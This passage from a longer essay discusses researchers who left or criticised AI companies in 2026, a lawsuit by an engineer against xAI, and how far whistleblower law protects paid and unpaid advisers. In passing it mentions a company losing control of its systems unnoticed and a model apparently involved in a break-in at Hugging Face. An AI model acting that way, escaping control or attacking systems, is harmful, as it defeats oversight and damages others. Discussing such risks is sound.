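Several people who left AI companies in 2026 publicly explained why. The best known was Jacob Coxon, who researched the early stage of model training and resigned from Anthropic in September, leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Coxon argued that their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he did not call it fake. Coxon also argued that people who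 saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Coxon resigned alone and was not a safety specialist, so his resignation might easily have gone unnoticed. But the next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger gave his own estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade as more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, wrote that this support from current staff distinguished Coxon's resignation from earlier ones. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, although calls for a slowdown from the heads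 of AI companies also helped to keep the subject in the news.

Hubinger's reply also shows that a well-placed employee can state a very unwelcome opinion without resigning. It is less clear evidence of how much dissent Anthropic tolerates. The company's leaders have often warned that AI is dangerous, so Hubinger agreed with them about the risk but was unusually blunt about the lack of a plan. An employee who publicly opposed the release of a particular model would test that tolerance much more.

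David Robinson, who left OpenAI that autumn after three and a half years, had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. He also told Simon that OpenAI's culture was broken (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety practices.

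Robinson mainly objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). This criticism is hard to act on because no single decision would fix the problem, whereas Axon could have postponed one announcement. But Robinson had helped tell the public how safe OpenAI's models were, and few outsiders could have known as much about how the company prepared for a launch.

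All of these people had been on a company's payroll, so ordinary employment evidently doesn't stop everyone from criticising an AI company, though it may stop many.

Leaving can also change what people think. Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, resigned in the late summer of 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that the company's existence made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he writes that this doubt grew much stronger over the next three months, as he talked to hundreds of people outside the company. He had come to worry that believing in Anthropic's good intentions made it easier for staff to justify compromises that kept the company ahead.

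This fits the experiments in which people came to favour the side they worked for. After leaving Anthropic's side, Zarkesh may have seen the same facts more clearly, or he may equally have been influenced by his new companions, many of whom worked in AI safety or at competitors. Either way, his opinion seems to have depended on the people around him. An adviser who spends her time with a company's staff could be influenced in the same way, even if she were paid only a dollar a year.

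### Whether to leave or stay

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI methods, urged employees to follow such examples. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admits that he played down the risks for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' main goal of shipping the next model. Bengio also runs LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI meant to be safe by design, and told his readers that it needed people like them. He was recruiting as well as giving moral advice, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

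Bengio accepts that there are reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. The former Axon board members likewise wrote in their resignation statement that serving on the board had shown them what companies were thinking of building, and that they had used this knowledge to inform legislators and the public. After they left, even a reporter who investigated Axon's drone plans couldn't find out whether the new council was advising on those plans.

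Former employees have the same problem. What they know about a company's unreleased models may be out of date within months, although the public may go on treating them as insiders for years. Joe Benton found a partial solution when he left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He won't have to rely entirely on what he remembers, although METR depends on companies for some of its access. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, so independent checks are needed.

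People who stay can also influence decisions that never become public. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, a job with no real equivalent outside an AI company. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), which he says he showed to communications staff at both organisations before publishing. He was speaking only for himself, and nothing suggests that they asked him to change anything. But knowing that an employer will read a draft first can make a writer more careful, and people who have left need not show it to anyone.

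Another reason to stay is that an adviser can resign later but can rarely return after resigning. Suppose she has a 5 per cent chance each year of preventing a serious mistake if she stays, and an 8 per cent chance of preventing one by resigning publicly now. Over three years, her chance of preventing at least one mistake by staying is about 14 per cent, so she should stay. If the company has stopped listening and her yearly chance has fallen to 1 per cent, her three-year chance is only about 3 per cent, and she would do more good by leaving.

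She has to estimate these chances herself, and she has reasons to overestimate what she can achieve by staying. She may enjoy the work or the access, or keep waiting for a more important occasion. She could reduce this risk by writing down in advance what would make her resign and giving a copy to somebody outside the company. The Axon members had something similar, because everyone could see from the operating principles what the company had to do.

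The argument for staying is stronger for employees than for most unpaid advisers. When an employee leaves, the company loses her skills and may replace her with someone who cares less about safety. An adviser who works four hours a month does little that staff would miss. The company may value her name more than her work, so withdrawing it may be the most effective thing she can do.

Hendrycks's departure from his advisory roles only partly fits this description, because people learned much more about Axon from the ethics board members' statement than they learned about the companies Hendrycks had advised from his departure.

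### An engineer's lawsuit against xAI

Employees who raise concerns internally may lose their jobs before they can resign. Devin Kim, an engineer, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in June 2026, alleging that xAI had fired him for pressing it to make Grok safer. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim joined xAI in 2024 and became one of its leaders within months. He claims that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and his supervisor, rejected his proposals and dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to senior managers.

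No court has ruled on these allegations, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment when Kim sued. Kim repeated some of the allegations to New York's city council in October 2026. He said he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He also said his boss had called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. Kang (2026) reports in *xAI Safety* that a SpaceX manager at the same hearing said she did not know about his dismissal.

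In the suit, Kim says that Musk expected xAI to carry out proper safety testing and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions. If this is true, an adviser who talked mainly to Musk, xAI's founder, could have found him entirely supportive while the tests he wanted were not being done. Kim would have known they were not, because he built some of the systems xAI used to train Grok. It is not known whether Kim and Hendrycks discussed any of this while Kim worked there.

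Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety announced Kim's appointment as its president a week before Kim sued xAI. If Hendrycks was still advising xAI then, he was probably not anxious to keep its goodwill, unless he didn't know about the lawsuit. The appointment is therefore better evidence of his independence of position than his salary was. But it also gives him a new tie, because he may want his colleague's case against xAI to succeed.

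### Whether the law protects an unpaid adviser

Kim can sue for retaliation because he was an employee. An adviser who loses her role for giving the same warning may not have that right.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
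| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any job | A suspected breach of the law |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, non-executive directors, volunteers and unpaid trainees | A breach of EU law in certain fields, including, since August 2026, the AI Act |

SB 53 can protect a safety employee who reports a grave enough danger even if it breaks no law, which is useful because much of what worries safety researchers is legal. But it took effect in January 2026, after Kim's dismissal, and it excludes advisers and many employees. Coxon would probably not have qualified, because he trained models rather than managing their risks.

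An adviser's pay partly determines whether she could count as an employee. American courts have mostly considered this in discrimination cases brought by volunteers, and they disagree. Some consider other factors only if the volunteer received substantial pay or benefits. In *Juino v. Livingston Parish Fire District No. 5* (2013), a federal appeals court ruled that a volunteer firefighter was not an employee, although she received $2 per emergency call, life insurance, a uniform and training. An adviser paid a dollar a year would therefore have a weak claim to employee status in that court.

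Another federal appeals court, in *Bryson v. Middlefield Volunteer Fire Department* (2011), treated pay as one factor among several, along with how far the organisation controlled the volunteers' work. An adviser might do only a little better under this test, because she usually decides for herself how and when to work. A California court ruled in *Mendoza v. Town of Ross* (2005) that an unpaid volunteer police worker was not an employee under the state's discrimination law, because pay was essential to employment.

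A properly paid adviser would have a better argument in California that she is an employee, because the law there presumes that anyone who provides services for pay is one unless the company can show otherwise. The presumption has many exceptions, some of them for professionals, so she might still lose. But an adviser who accepts only token pay to make herself more independent may be giving up her best route to legal protection.

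The European directive avoids most of this difficulty by explicitly protecting volunteers and self-employed people. It forbids retaliation such as ending a contract early, and a company can't use a confidentiality agreement to punish a protected report. The adviser must normally report to the company or a public authority before she goes to the press, unless the danger is imminent. Her report must also concern a breach of EU law, so the directive wouldn't help her if she thought a release was lawful but unwise. It would rarely help an American who advises an American company.

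Even if an unpaid adviser could sue, she would have little to gain financially. Someone in Kim's position can claim lost salary and perhaps lost shares, but an adviser paid one dollar a year who lost three years of her role would have lost only three dollars in pay. A lawyer who works for a share of the damages would probably turn her down. She might prefer to be reinstated, but few companies would listen to an adviser whom a judge had forced on them.

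An adviser can obtain some of this protection by contract before she starts. The company could promise to let her report dangers to public authorities and publish her reasons if she leaves, and to reimburse her legal costs if it sues her for doing either. Axon's confidentiality agreement would be a good starting point, but it covered everything about unreleased products, which at an AI company may include the most dangerous systems. If an adviser bound by Axon's terms had seen warning signs before the break-in at Hugging Face, she could not have told the public, because OpenAI hadn't released the model mainly responsible.
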